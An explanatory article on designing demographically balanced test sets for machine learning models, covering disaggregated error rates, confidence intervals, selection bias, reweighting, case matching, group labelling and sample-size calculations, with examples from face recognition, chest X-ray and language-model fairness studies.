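# Building demographically balanced test sets for machine learning models, and the trade-off between size and balance

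## How an overall test score hides a group's errors

A machine learning model learns from examples to make a judgement, such as whether two photographs show the same person or whether a scan shows signs of disease. Its developers then measure it on a test set, made up of examples that they kept out of training and know the right answers to. The model's error rate is the share of these examples it gets wrong, and its accuracy is the share it gets right. Developers commonly report a single figure for the whole test set, which doesn't show whose cases the model got wrong.

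To see how errors differ between groups, researchers sort the test results by group. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) call this disaggregated evaluation, which means assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people, for instance by race or gender. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires the same for clinical trial results. The practice has become common enough in machine learning that *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes it as a reporting standard. A disparity, or gap, is the difference between two groups in error rate or another performance measure.

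Measuring a gap between groups requires enough people from each group, reliable information about who belongs to which group, and answers that the evaluators trust. A reference set is a collection made for this purpose and used to measure models, never to train them. Reference sets are expensive, so they are usually small. Reusing large existing collections costs much less, but some groups make up most of the people in them, and those people were often included for reasons that have little to do with sound measurement.

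### The arithmetic of the average

An overall error rate is a weighted average of the groups' error rates, and each group's weight is its share of the test set:

$$\text{overall error} = \sum_g (\text{share of group } g) \times (\text{error rate of group } g)$$

Suppose that 5% of a test set comes from group B and 95% from group A, and that a model errs on 30% of the group B examples and 1% of the group A examples. The overall error rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.45%, which looks low even though group B accounts for 61% of the mistakes. If the developers closed the gap by reducing group B's error rate to 1%, the overall score would improve by only 1.45 percentage points.

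The weights also affect how much the overall score improves when a developer reduces one group's error. Halving group A's error, from 1% to 0.5%, improves the score by 0.475 percentage points, as much as cutting group B's from 30% to 20.5%. A model that erred on 2.5% of both groups would rank below the original model, because its overall error would be 2.5% rather than 2.45%. Barocas and colleagues give an extreme case in which a system is right on all 90 examples from one group and wrong on all 10 from another, yet has an accuracy of 90%.

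Averaging can also hide errors within a group. In a yes-or-no task, a model can miss real positives or flag negatives by mistake. The true positive rate, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of real positives, such as patients with a disease, that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it flags. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports on one group, men with a high body mass index, for whom the model's accuracy was 89% and its false positive rate 5%. But its true positive rate was 10%, so it missed nine in ten of the men it should have flagged. These figures fit together if only about 7% of the group were positive, so that the healthy majority dominated the group's accuracy just as group A dominated the average above. Groups often differ in this share of positives, called the base rate, as well as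 in size. According to *meval* (2025), which presents a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, that makes some standard measures, such as the area under a precision-recall curve, unsuitable for comparing groups.

### How uncertain a group's error rate is

A test set is a sample, and a second sample of the same size would give a slightly different error rate. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases it is

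$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out for tests of language models. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, are strict about what such an interval means. If researchers compute 95% intervals again and again in valid studies, 95% of them will on average contain the true value. No single interval has a 95% probability of being right.

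Suppose a test set has 200 people from each of two groups, and the model errs on 10 people in group A (5%) and 20 in group B (10%). The standard errors are 1.5 and 2.1 points, which gives intervals of about 2% to 8% for group A and 6% to 14% for group B. The gap of 5 points has a standard error of 2.6 points, the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, so its interval runs from just below zero to a little over 10 points. The results are compatible with no gap at all and with a gap of 10 points. Many researchers would write that they found "no significant difference", and many readers would take this to mean that the groups fare equally well. Greenland and colleagues list that reading among the common mistakes, because a small study can easily miss a large effect.

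Power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a stated size if the gap exists. If two groups' true error rates are 5% and 10%, a test with 200 people per group has a power of slightly under 50%. With 1,000 people per group, the power is about 99%.

All of this assumes that the test cases are independent. Ten photographs of one person provide less information than one photograph each of ten people. Miller found that on one reading test, with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

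### Balanced, representative and unbiased sets

People who ask for a "fair" test set may mean one that is balanced, representative, or unbiased. A balanced set has about equal numbers of examples from each group. A representative set has groups and kinds of case in the same proportions as among the people who will encounter the model. In an unbiased set, a case's chance of being included does not depend, within any group, on how well the model does on it.

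People have used the word "representative" for all three. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) draws on the work of the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller, who in 1979 classified what their colleagues meant by a representative sample. Some meant a miniature of the population, others meant coverage of all its parts, and others meant that no selective force had been at work. The first is representativeness in the sense used here, and the third is unbiasedness. Coverage is the closest to balance, though it requires only that every group be present. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) observes that machine learning researchers also use the word more loosely, roughly as a synonym for "real-world".

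A test set can have any one of these properties without the other two. A company might use face recognition to open its doors and have a workforce that is 90% group A and 10% group B.

- The company tests 200 employees from each group, taking only people whose photographs the software processed without trouble. This set is balanced. Its proportions are wrong for the workforce, and the hard cases are missing.
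- It asks for volunteers and accepts 360 from group A and 40 from group B, with the same mix of ages and sexes as the workforce. On everything the company recorded, the set is representative. But employees whom the door kept turning away have gone back to using a key, and they do not volunteer.
- It draws 300 names at random from group A and 100 from group B, and tests everyone it has drawn. This set is unbiased, with neither equal groups nor the workforce's proportions.

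In the second example, the test set matches the workforce only on what the company recorded. A set that matched it in every respect would also contain the right number of hard cases. But nobody can check such a match, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard note that making a test set a miniature of the population becomes less workable as samples shrink, because a small set cannot reproduce every combination of traits.

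Two hundred names drawn at random from each group would make a test set that is both balanced and unbiased, a good basis for measuring the gap between the groups' error rates. But its raw average would misstate the error rate for the company's workforce as a whole. If the groups' error rates were 5% and 10%, the average would be 7.5%, while the workforce's overall rate would be 5.5%.

### Imbalance makes an estimate uncertain, selection bias makes it wrong

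Unequal group sizes make the measured gap between two groups' error rates less precise, but they don't bias it. If 380 of the 400 people in the earlier example, with true error rates of 5% and 10%, came from group A and only 20 from group B, the standard error of the gap would rise from 2.6 to 6.8 points. The interval around a measured gap of 5 points would then stretch from about −8 to +18, making the estimate nearly useless. Results from many repeated studies would still average out at the true gap, and adding more people from group B would narrow the interval around it.

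*Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) tested models that read ultrasound images of the heart. For white patients, the confidence interval for balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives) was 21.1 percentage points wide. For the other racial and ethnic groups, it was between 66.6 and 100 points wide, and an interval of 100 points covers every possible score. The paper rightly calls its results exploratory, since the data could neither show a disparity between these groups nor rule one out.

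Selection bias is a systematic difference between the cases collected and the cases of interest, and it does not shrink as the set grows. Suppose a team gathers photographs with a face-detection program that tends to miss the same faces the model misjudges. Of every 1,000 photographs from group B, the model would misjudge 100, but the program discards 60 of these, leaving 40 errors in 940 photographs, or 4.3%. In group A, the model would misjudge 50 of every 1,000, and the program discards 10 of these, leaving 40 errors in 990, or 4.0%. The measured gap is about 0.2 points, while the true gap is 5. With 100,000 photographs from each group, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.4 points. Although the set would be very large and perfectly balanced, the interval would be far from the true gap because its formula accounts only for random sampling error and assumes that the sampling is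 unbiased.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) point out in *Gender Shades* that most large face collections began with a face detector. The makers of MegaFace, then the largest public collection, used a detector to pick a million pictures from a stock of 100 million, so any systematic fault in the detector carried over into the collection. Barocas and colleagues note that an evaluator who tests a face identification system only on faces that software has already detected will never see a disparity that arises in detection. Splitting the results by group does not fix this. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that under selection bias the group results themselves may be invalid unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how cases were selected.

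### The older face test sets

The call for balanced test sets became prominent through face analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two public sets: IJB-A, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2015 with pictures of 500 public figures, and Adience, a 2014 set for testing gender and age classifiers. One of the researchers labelled a photograph of each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification of skin types from dermatology, and they counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A (398 of 500) and 86.2% of Adience (1,892 of the 2,194 people they could label). Neither set was suitable for comparing groups defined by both skin type and gender, so they built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (2017) from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three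 European countries.

| Test set | People | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark | 1,270 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The 4.4% share in IJB-A amounts to 22 women. If a model made errors on a fifth of them, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate would run from roughly 3% to 37%. IJB-A was designed to be geographically diverse, and its pictures were deliberately chosen without a face detector, which guarded against one source of selection bias. The set was still severely imbalanced.

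The mix of groups in a test set can also make the overall error rate look lower. IBM's gender classifier, one of three commercial products tested in *Gender Shades*, misclassified 12.1% of the people in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. If the four groups had appeared in the same proportions as in IJB-A, and the error rate within each group had stayed the same, its overall error rate would have been about 5%.

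Face datasets still skew towards White and lighter-skinned people, despite earlier criticism. *SynthFaces* (Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues, 2026) found that White faces made up between 62.7% and 88.0% of the image pairs in five standard face recognition tests. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) found that widely used face collections still lean towards lighter skin. Even FACET and FairFace, designed with fairness in mind, contain few people from the darker half of a ten-tone scale. Both teams used software to label the faces. Matias and colleagues' skin tone model picked the exact tone only 43% of the time on their own test data, though it came within one tone 87% of the time, so the general lean is more trustworthy than the share of any single tone.

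Barocas and colleagues say that an evaluation meant to give conclusive evidence about future users needs a test set that is roughly balanced across the groups of interest and has enough data on each. They add that this is hard when there are many groups, and reusing what is already on the web rarely achieves it. The most ambitious recent attempt to collect suitable pictures from scratch is Sony AI's FHIBE. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom agreed to the use of their pictures.

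## Choosing what the test set should represent

To compare a model's performance between groups, a team usually does best with about equal numbers from each. To estimate how much harm the model's errors will do in use, it needs the groups in the same proportions as in the population. To find out whether a gap would remain if the groups' cases were alike, it needs groups matched on age, disease, lighting or whatever else affects performance. A single test set rarely serves all three purposes well, though reweighting can sometimes convert the results of one design into those of another.

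Barocas and colleagues treat the goal as the first choice in designing an evaluation. They distinguish evaluations meant to establish that a disparity exists from those meant to find its cause. They also distinguish questions about particular people from questions about anyone who might encounter the system. When the newsroom ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, it examined the scores of specific defendants, so its data had to cover those defendants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition products for disparities that could affect people in general, and this kind of evaluation is harder to design.

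### Equal counts and population shares

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* is a typical example of using equal counts. The researchers selected 480 chest X-rays, with the same number from each subgroup by sex, age and race. They compared how well a model and three radiologists could tell a patient's sex, age and race from the image alone. This comparison did not require the 480 patients to resemble any hospital's patient population.

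In the earlier door example, the workforce is 90% group A and 10% group B. Suppose the face recognition system wrongly refuses 5% of group A and 10% of group B, and the company can test 400 people. Testing equal numbers from each group measures the gap between these error rates much more precisely. The standard error of the gap is 2.6 percentage points with 200 people from each group, as before, and 4.9 points with 360 from group A and 40 from group B, which matches the workforce's proportions.

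In a workforce of 10,000, the face recognition door would lock out 450 people from group A and 100 from group B. Members of group B are twice as likely to be locked out, but most of the people locked out belong to group A. A company choosing between face recognition and key cards needs the total of 550. For a discrimination complaint, the separate rates for each group matter more.

A balanced set can still provide the total, if the evaluator knows each group's share of the population, $\pi_g$. The evaluator multiplies each group's measured error rate $\hat{e}_g$ by that share and adds up the results:

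$$\hat{e}_{\text{population}} = \sum_g \pi_g\,\hat{e}_g \qquad\qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\sum_g \pi_g^2\,\frac{\hat{e}_g(1-\hat{e}_g)}{n_g}}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of people tested in group *g*. For the workforce this gives 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5%, with a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with the 1.1 points that the 360–40 set would have given. The balanced set is slightly less precise for the overall figure but much more precise for the gap between groups, so the best split of a fixed budget depends on which estimate matters more.

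Reweighting corrects the proportions between groups but doesn't change the cases within each group. If the company tested only day-shift staff, and the camera performs worse at night, the weighted figure will be too low. For the same reason, correcting a large biased collection with weights requires stronger assumptions. The weights must also fit the metric. Sensitivity is an average over real positives, so each group's weight must be its share of the positives, not of the whole population.

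A test set can be balanced by gender in its number of people or its number of pictures, and the two could give different accuracy gaps between men and women. In face identification, a program searches a gallery for another picture of the same person, so extra pictures of someone raise the chance of a match. *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (2022) varied the gender mix of its test sets, once by changing the number of people and once by changing the number of pictures per person. When the number of pictures varied, the program was equally accurate for men and women at about 30% male images, not at 50%. When the number of people varied, no mix made accuracy equal.

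### A stratified sample that is still uneven

Stratified sampling means dividing a source into groups and sampling from each group separately. It produces a balanced set only if the sampler takes the same number from every group. If the sampler takes the same fraction of each group, the sample keeps the source's proportions.

Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, took their faces from UTKFace, a public collection of more than 20,000 pictures. They kept adults aged 25 to 65 and randomly selected 10% of those, stratified jointly by age, gender and race. The result was 1,505 faces:

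| Race label | Faces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| White | 622 | 41% |
| Black | 353 | 23% |
| Indian | 276 | 18% |
| Asian | 171 | 11% |
| Other | 83 | 6% |

Only 110 of the faces in the sample belong to people aged 60 or over. The sample has roughly the same demographic mix as the adults in UTKFace, which is neither balanced nor a random sample of the people a hiring or hospital system would be used on.

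The team asked eight vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, the same 69 questions about hiring, law and healthcare for every face. For many questions, such as whether the person poses a security threat, the only sound answer was that this could not be determined from a picture. Each model gave more than 100,000 answers, but only 171 of the faces were Asian. In healthcare, the model InternVL3 gave an unfavourable answer 0.9% of the time for Black faces and 0.1% for Asian faces, which the paper reports as a ninefold difference. Six healthcare questions had an unfavourable option, so these rates amount to about 19 of 2,118 answers for Black faces and 1 of 1,026 for Asian faces. One more unfavourable answer about an Asian face would have roughly halved the ratio. The paper lists its lack of confidence intervals as a limitation.

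Its main finding is much more reliable because it does not depend on comparing small groups. In 99% of cases, Llama-3.2-Vision, the weakest model, assigned people a role or status that the picture could not support, and the rate was nearly the same for every group.

### Balancing the outcome as well as the groups

Builders of medical test sets often balance the outcome too, with as many ill patients as healthy ones, because a random sample would contain few ill patients. This changes the meaning of some metrics. The one it changes most is precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that are right. Precision depends on sensitivity, on specificity (the share of real negatives that the model correctly leaves unflagged) and on prevalence, the share of cases that are positive:

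$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{prevalence})}$$

If a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is tested on 500 ill and 500 healthy patients, it flags 450 ill patients and 50 healthy ones, so 90% of its positive predictions are right. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 45 ill patients and 95 healthy ones, so 32% of its positive predictions are right. A hospital where 5% of patients are ill would therefore find that about two in three alarms were false, even if the model's positive predictions were 90% correct on a half-and-half test set.

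Balancing a test set by diagnosis can also hide a difference in precision between groups. If 20% of group A and 5% of group B have the disease, precision is 69% for group A and 32% for group B, even though the model is equally sensitive and specific in both. If half the test patients in each group were ill and half were healthy, precision would be 90% for both groups.

An evaluator who knows the real prevalence can put it into the formula and recover the right precision if the ill and healthy patients in the test set are typical. But if, for example, the ill patients came from a specialist ward and had advanced disease, the model would probably detect a larger share of them than of early cases, and adjusting for prevalence would not correct for the difference.

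### Matching the cases

A performance gap between groups of equal size may come from some other difference between them. Barocas and colleagues say that an evaluation meant to be conclusive has to account for every factor that affects performance, including the surroundings and people's behaviour. This is so difficult that they regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory.

Face images can vary widely in lighting even when a dataset is demographically balanced. *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (2023) examined three demographically balanced face datasets and found that the average brightness of their images ranged from less than 10 to over 220, on a scale of 0 to 255. It proposed a test set with fewer poor images and less variation in quality, so that image quality would interfere less with comparisons between groups.

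In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the gap between two groups' face-matching scores disappears when the lighting is alike. They used mugshots of 2,798 Caucasian and 5,929 African American women, and a program that scores how similar two pictures of the same woman are. The Caucasian women's scores were lower on average, so the program is more likely to miss a true match for them. They measured the gap with d′, the distance between the two groups' score distributions relative to their spread.

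One experiment matched each pair of pictures of a Caucasian woman with a pair of an African American woman that had the same difference in brightness between its two pictures, then kept the pairs with the smallest differences. d′ fell by 24.2% with 10,000 pairs per group, by 30.4% with 5,000, and by 46.8% with 1,000. Another experiment selected pairs by the shape of the brightness distribution across the face and dropped every picture whose distribution had a single peak. Many of the dropped pictures in the Caucasian group were overexposed. The largest reduction in d′ in this experiment was 57.6%, with 3,000 pairs per group.

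These reductions probably overstate the effect of matching alone, because the selection also kept better pictures. The average score rose in both groups, so the remaining cases were easier. In the experiment that most directly matched the brightness distributions across the two groups, d′ fell by 27% to 33%, and closer matches did not consistently reduce it further. The 1,000 pairs behind the 46.8% figure are only about 3% of the 33,470 Caucasian pairs the team started with. They are useful for studying the role of lighting, but they would be a poor basis for predicting how often the program fails.

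Whether to match lighting at all depends on the purpose of the test. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, point out that sensitivity to lighting can be linked to skin tone. If a camera at a border gate exposes one group's faces badly, people in that group get turned away whatever the cause. A test with matched lighting would help an engineer find the fault, but it would show a smaller gap between groups than the one at the gate.

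### Why the best possible predictor can have unequal error rates

Pfohl and colleagues show why a well-trained model may not perform equally well for every group, even when tested on plenty of representative data. They consider a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome *Y*, such as a disease, from inputs *X*. The best predictor that any amount of data and training could produce, called Bayes-optimal, assigns each person the true probability of *Y* given *X*.

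Suppose some patients have clear symptoms and others have unclear ones. In both group A and group B, the best possible predictor is wrong for 5% of the clear cases and 40% of the unclear cases. In group A 90% of patients have clear symptoms, and in group B 60% do. The predictor's error rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5% in group A and 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19% in group B. The 10.5-point gap is real, so a larger test set would not remove it, and no model with these inputs could have a lower error rate in either group.

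This pattern, in which the groups differ in their inputs but the same inputs carry the same risk, is covariate shift. Pfohl and colleagues work through it and three other simple causal structures:

| Structure | What differs between the groups | What to match on to remove the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | The inputs |
| Outcome shift | The risk that goes with the same inputs, because of an unrecorded factor | Neither inputs nor outcome is enough |
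| Label shift | How common the outcome is | The outcome |
| Presentation shift | How the outcome shows up in the inputs | Neither inputs nor outcome is enough |

Under covariate and outcome shift, the inputs influence the outcome, as smoking influences cancer. Under label and presentation shift, the outcome produces the inputs, as pneumonia produces shadows on an X-ray. Real data often combine several of these shifts. The last column applies to models that do not use group membership as an input.

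None of these structures guarantees equal average performance across groups, even for the best possible predictor. Label shift comes closest, because a model that ignores group membership will have the same sensitivity and specificity in every group. Its precision will still differ, as it did for the disease with a prevalence of 20% in one group and 5% in the other. Under the other three structures, sensitivity and specificity will generally differ too.

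Giving the model each person's group can improve its predictions when the same inputs carry different risks in different groups. If the model is then the best possible for every group, comparing people with the same risk score removes the gap under all four structures. The raw gap that remains comes from one group having more people whose outcomes are hard to predict.

#### What selection bias does to these comparisons

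Instead of comparing error rates, an evaluator can use a conditional independence test, which checks whether the outcome still depends on group among people with the same score or the same inputs. If it does, the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. Selection bias can distort the results of both methods.

Suppose 600 people in each group have the same symptoms, and 300 of them are ill in group A and 400 in group B. A clinic's records include 80% of the healthy people in both groups, but 50% of the ill people in group A and only 25% in group B (inclusion rates that Pfohl and colleagues used in one of their simulations). The records then hold 150 ill and 240 healthy people from group A, and 100 ill and 160 healthy from group B, so 38.5% of the recorded people in each group are ill.

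A conditional independence test on these records would show no difference between the groups. A model that classified everyone in them as healthy would have an error rate of 38.5% for both groups. In the full population, its error rate would be 50% for group A and 67% for group B.

Selection does less damage when it depends only on the inputs or only on the group. The best predictor for each group then still gives the right probabilities in the full population, although its average error rate may change.

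#### What weighted evaluation adds

To find out whether a particular factor *V* explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with a reweighted version of the whole population. They weight every case by the probability that a person with that value of *V* belongs to group *a*, so that the weighted population has the same mix of *V* as the group. They then calculate

$$T_a = (\text{performance in group } a) - (\text{performance in the weighted population})$$

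In the example with clear and unclear symptoms, if the groups are equally large, a clear case has a 40% chance of belonging to group B and an unclear case has an 80% chance. Weighting the whole population by these probabilities gives a mix of 60% clear and 40% unclear cases. The population's weighted error rate is then 19%, the same as group B's, so *T* is zero and the mix of symptoms explains the difference. Because the weights never exceed 1, this method avoids the unstable estimates that result when dividing by small probabilities lets a few cases dominate.

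A *T* of zero does not mean that the model is good. If the model got 60% of the unclear cases wrong because its training data contained too few of them, *T* would still be zero, since the errors would be equally common in both groups' unclear cases. Group B would bear most of the harm from a fault that better training could fix. The paper acknowledges this and recommends reporting weighted results alongside the ordinary group results.

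They also tried the method on US census records from California, grouped by race and ethnicity. The recorded inputs explained much of the difference in performance between groups when the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The inputs generally did not do so when the task was to predict whether someone had public health insurance, and knowing a person's race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group.

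### Chest X-rays matched for age and disease

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) applied matching to a disparity that earlier researchers had reported, using two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. In CheXpert's test set of 38,240 scans, 78% came from White patients, 15% from Asian patients and 7% from Black patients. The Black patients were several years younger on average, and fewer of them had a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs.

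The team first measured the models on the original test sets. They then sampled scans from these sets with replacement to build new ones in which the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rate. They looked at two labels, "pleural effusion" and "no finding". For "no finding", a false positive is the dangerous error, because it means the model declares a sick patient healthy.

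| Measure | White, original | Black, original | White, matched | Black, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", false positive rate, CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| "No finding", false positive rate, MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| "Pleural effusion", sensitivity, CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| "Pleural effusion", sensitivity, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

For "no finding", the gap disappeared in CheXpert and shrank from 6 points to 1 in MIMIC-CXR. For pleural effusion, it barely changed. Models trained on one collection and tested on the other showed similar gaps, which also suggests that the make-up of the test sets contributed substantially to them. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the "no finding" gap came mainly from differences between the groups' patients, but that the models do detect pleural effusion less well in Black patients.

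The first conclusion is about causes, and the matched figure doesn't change the error rate in the original CheXpert test set, where the model wrongly cleared 23% of the Black patients who had an abnormality. Prevalence is also unlikely to be the whole cause. Pfohl and colleagues' analysis implies that a difference in prevalence alone would leave false positive rates equal, so age or the mix of diseases probably contributed.

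The matched sets look more precise than they are. For Black patients with no finding in CheXpert, the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 80% to 88% on the original set and from 80% to 82% on the matched one. But the original set had only 312 such scans, and drawing them repeatedly narrowed the interval without adding any patients. Matching also cannot correct wrong labels. Glocker and colleagues warn that if doctors systematically misdiagnosed some groups, only careful relabelling would help.

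### Paired prompts for language models

Matching existing cases works only for factors that someone has recorded. With text, researchers can write the matched cases themselves and change only the demographic group. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, call these counterfactual datasets. WinoBias, for example, tests whether a model's reading of a pronoun depends on gender. It has sentences in which a doctor asks a nurse for help, with "her" in one version and "him" in the other. CrowS-Pairs contrasts sentences that fit a stereotype with versions that do not.

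Pairing also makes a small set more precise, because each prompt serves as its own comparison. Suppose that a model errs on 10 of 200 prompts when they name group A and on 20 of the same 200 when they name group B. With unrelated prompts, the 5-point gap would again have a standard error of 2.6 points, and its interval would include zero. With pairs, only the prompts on which the two versions differ contribute to the gap. If *b* prompts fail only for group A and *c* only for group B, out of *n* pairs, the standard error is

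$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

If 8 prompts fail in both versions, then *b* is 2 and *c* is 12. The standard error falls to 1.8 points, and the interval runs from 1.4 to 8.6 points.

A pair of test sentences must differ in only one respect. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a test set for sentiment analysis, by comparing a sentence spoken by a Black woman with the same sentence spoken by a White man. A difference in the model's scores would indicate bias, but it could come from race, gender or the combination. Adding versions spoken by a White woman and a Black man would separate these effects.

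Templates like these give tight control but less variety, as Zhang and colleagues note, and most of the datasets are in English. They also measure how a model reacts to a group's name, not how well it serves the group's members, who may write about other topics and in other words. Barocas and colleagues describe a speech recognition study with a similar design, in which Black and white speakers read the same words. Because the words were identical, the researchers could be fairly sure that the higher error rates for Black speakers came from the part of the system that models sound, but they could not test how the systems handle differences in vocabulary or grammar.

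### Choosing the groups and their labels

All of these designs require the evaluator to decide which groups to compare and how to tell who belongs to them. Andrews and colleagues recommend asking the people in the pictures which groups they belong to. Annotators who guess from a photograph are less accurate about people outside their own demographic group, and makeup and facial expression affect how old someone looks. In one large image collection, annotators could not assign 40.2% of the people to an age group. Curators often discard images on which annotators disagree, which may remove people who don't fit a stereotype, such as those of mixed ethnicity. If models also perform worse on these faces, discarding them introduces selection bias.

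Race is a particularly difficult category to use in an international test set because countries define it differently and the definitions change over time. FairFace labeled people's physical appearance using categories from the US census, which the Census Bureau says reflect a social definition. Andrews and colleagues suggest recording ancestry instead, by asking people which regions of the world their ancestors came from and letting them choose more than one. Xiang and colleagues did this for FHIBE, with 20 subregions. Ancestry is more stable, but it can't replace race in every evaluation. For example, an audit of racial discrimination would need to distinguish between a white and a Black South African, who could both truthfully choose Southern Africa.

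FHIBE also records pronouns rather than gender. Xiang and colleagues reasoned that pronouns are more likely to be public already, while gender identity and sex can be sensitive information, especially for minorities. Andrews and colleagues recommend recording each person's exact age in years when the picture was taken, so that later users can form whatever age bands they need.

Skin tone is closer than ancestry to what a camera records, so it is useful for studying why a vision model fails. FHIBE uses the six Fitzpatrick types, while some other collections use ten tones. A finer scale can reveal more, but neighbouring tones are easier to confuse, and lighting affects how dark skin looks in a photograph. Skin tone is also an imperfect stand-in for ancestry. Xiang and colleagues found much larger disparities between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by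 either one, although dividing people into more and smaller groups also tends to widen the largest gap by chance. Two test sets that both label skin tone are not necessarily interchangeable, since FHIBE and FACET gave opposite results on which skin tones a person detector handled better.

Wrong group labels distort results most when a group is rare. Suppose that 5% of a large pool belongs to group B, and that annotators or software label 90% of each group correctly. Out of 1,000 people, 45 members of group B and 95 members of group A would be labelled "B", so only 32% of the people with that label would belong to group B. If the model's true error rates were 5% for group A and 10% for group B, and the labelling mistakes were unrelated to the model's mistakes, the measured rates would be about 5.0% and 6.6%. A test set with equal numbers from each label would look balanced, but the measured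 gap would be about 1.6 percentage points instead of 5.

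## How many examples each group needs

Testing 200 people from each group, as in the first example, gives slightly less than an even chance of detecting a gap between error rates of 5% and 10%. Before collecting any data, an evaluator can calculate how many people would make detection likely. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) adapts the standard calculation, also used in clinical trials, to the measures that fairness audits use.

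### The sample size formula

If the evaluator tests $n_A$ people from group A and $n_B$ from group B, the variance of the measured gap, which is the square of its standard error, is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of a single person's result in each group. For an error rate *e*, this variance is *e*(1 − *e*).

The evaluator then sets four quantities. The significance level, usually 5%, limits how often the test detects a gap that does not exist. The power is usually 80%. The tolerated gap $d_0$, often zero, is the largest difference the evaluator would accept, and *d* is the gap the test should be able to detect.

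The test declares a disparity when the measured gap exceeds $d_0$ by more than 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is *d*, 80% of measured gaps will lie above *d* minus 0.84 standard errors. The power is therefore 80% when these two points coincide, which happens when *d* − $d_0$ equals 2.80 standard errors. If a fraction *p* of the *N* people comes from group A, solving for *N* gives

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(d-d_0)^2}\left(\frac{\sigma_A^2}{p} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{1-p}\right)$$

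For error rates of 5% and 10%, groups of equal size and no tolerated gap, the required total is 7.85 × (0.0475/0.5 + 0.09/0.5) / 0.05², or 864 people, 432 from each group. For a power of 90%, the 0.84 becomes 1.28 and the total rises to about 1,160.

The same formula gives the minimum detectable gap for a set of a given size. If group A's error rate is 5% and group B's is higher, the gaps that a test would find with 80% power are:

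| People per group | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 50 | 19 points |
| 100 | 12 points |
| 200 | 8 points |
| 500 | 4.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 5,000 | 1.3 points |

A test set with 50 people per group can show that a model fails one group badly, but if the error rate were 5% in one group and 10% in another, it would miss the difference about five times in six.

Which disparities an audit finds significant depends partly on how much data it has for each comparison. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit procedure on synthetic patient records with known disparities, dividing the patients by 15 attributes, such as insurance status and income. The number of significant results for an attribute had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of its gap and 0.78 with the gap divided by its minimum detectable gap.

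Singh and colleagues describe a one-sided test, which checks only for worse performance in the group that the auditor expects to do worse. A one-sided test at the 5% level would use 1.645, not 1.96. Using 1.96 lowers the false alarm rate to 2.5% but requires 27% more people. The stricter value is sensible when an auditor can't be sure in advance which group will do worse.

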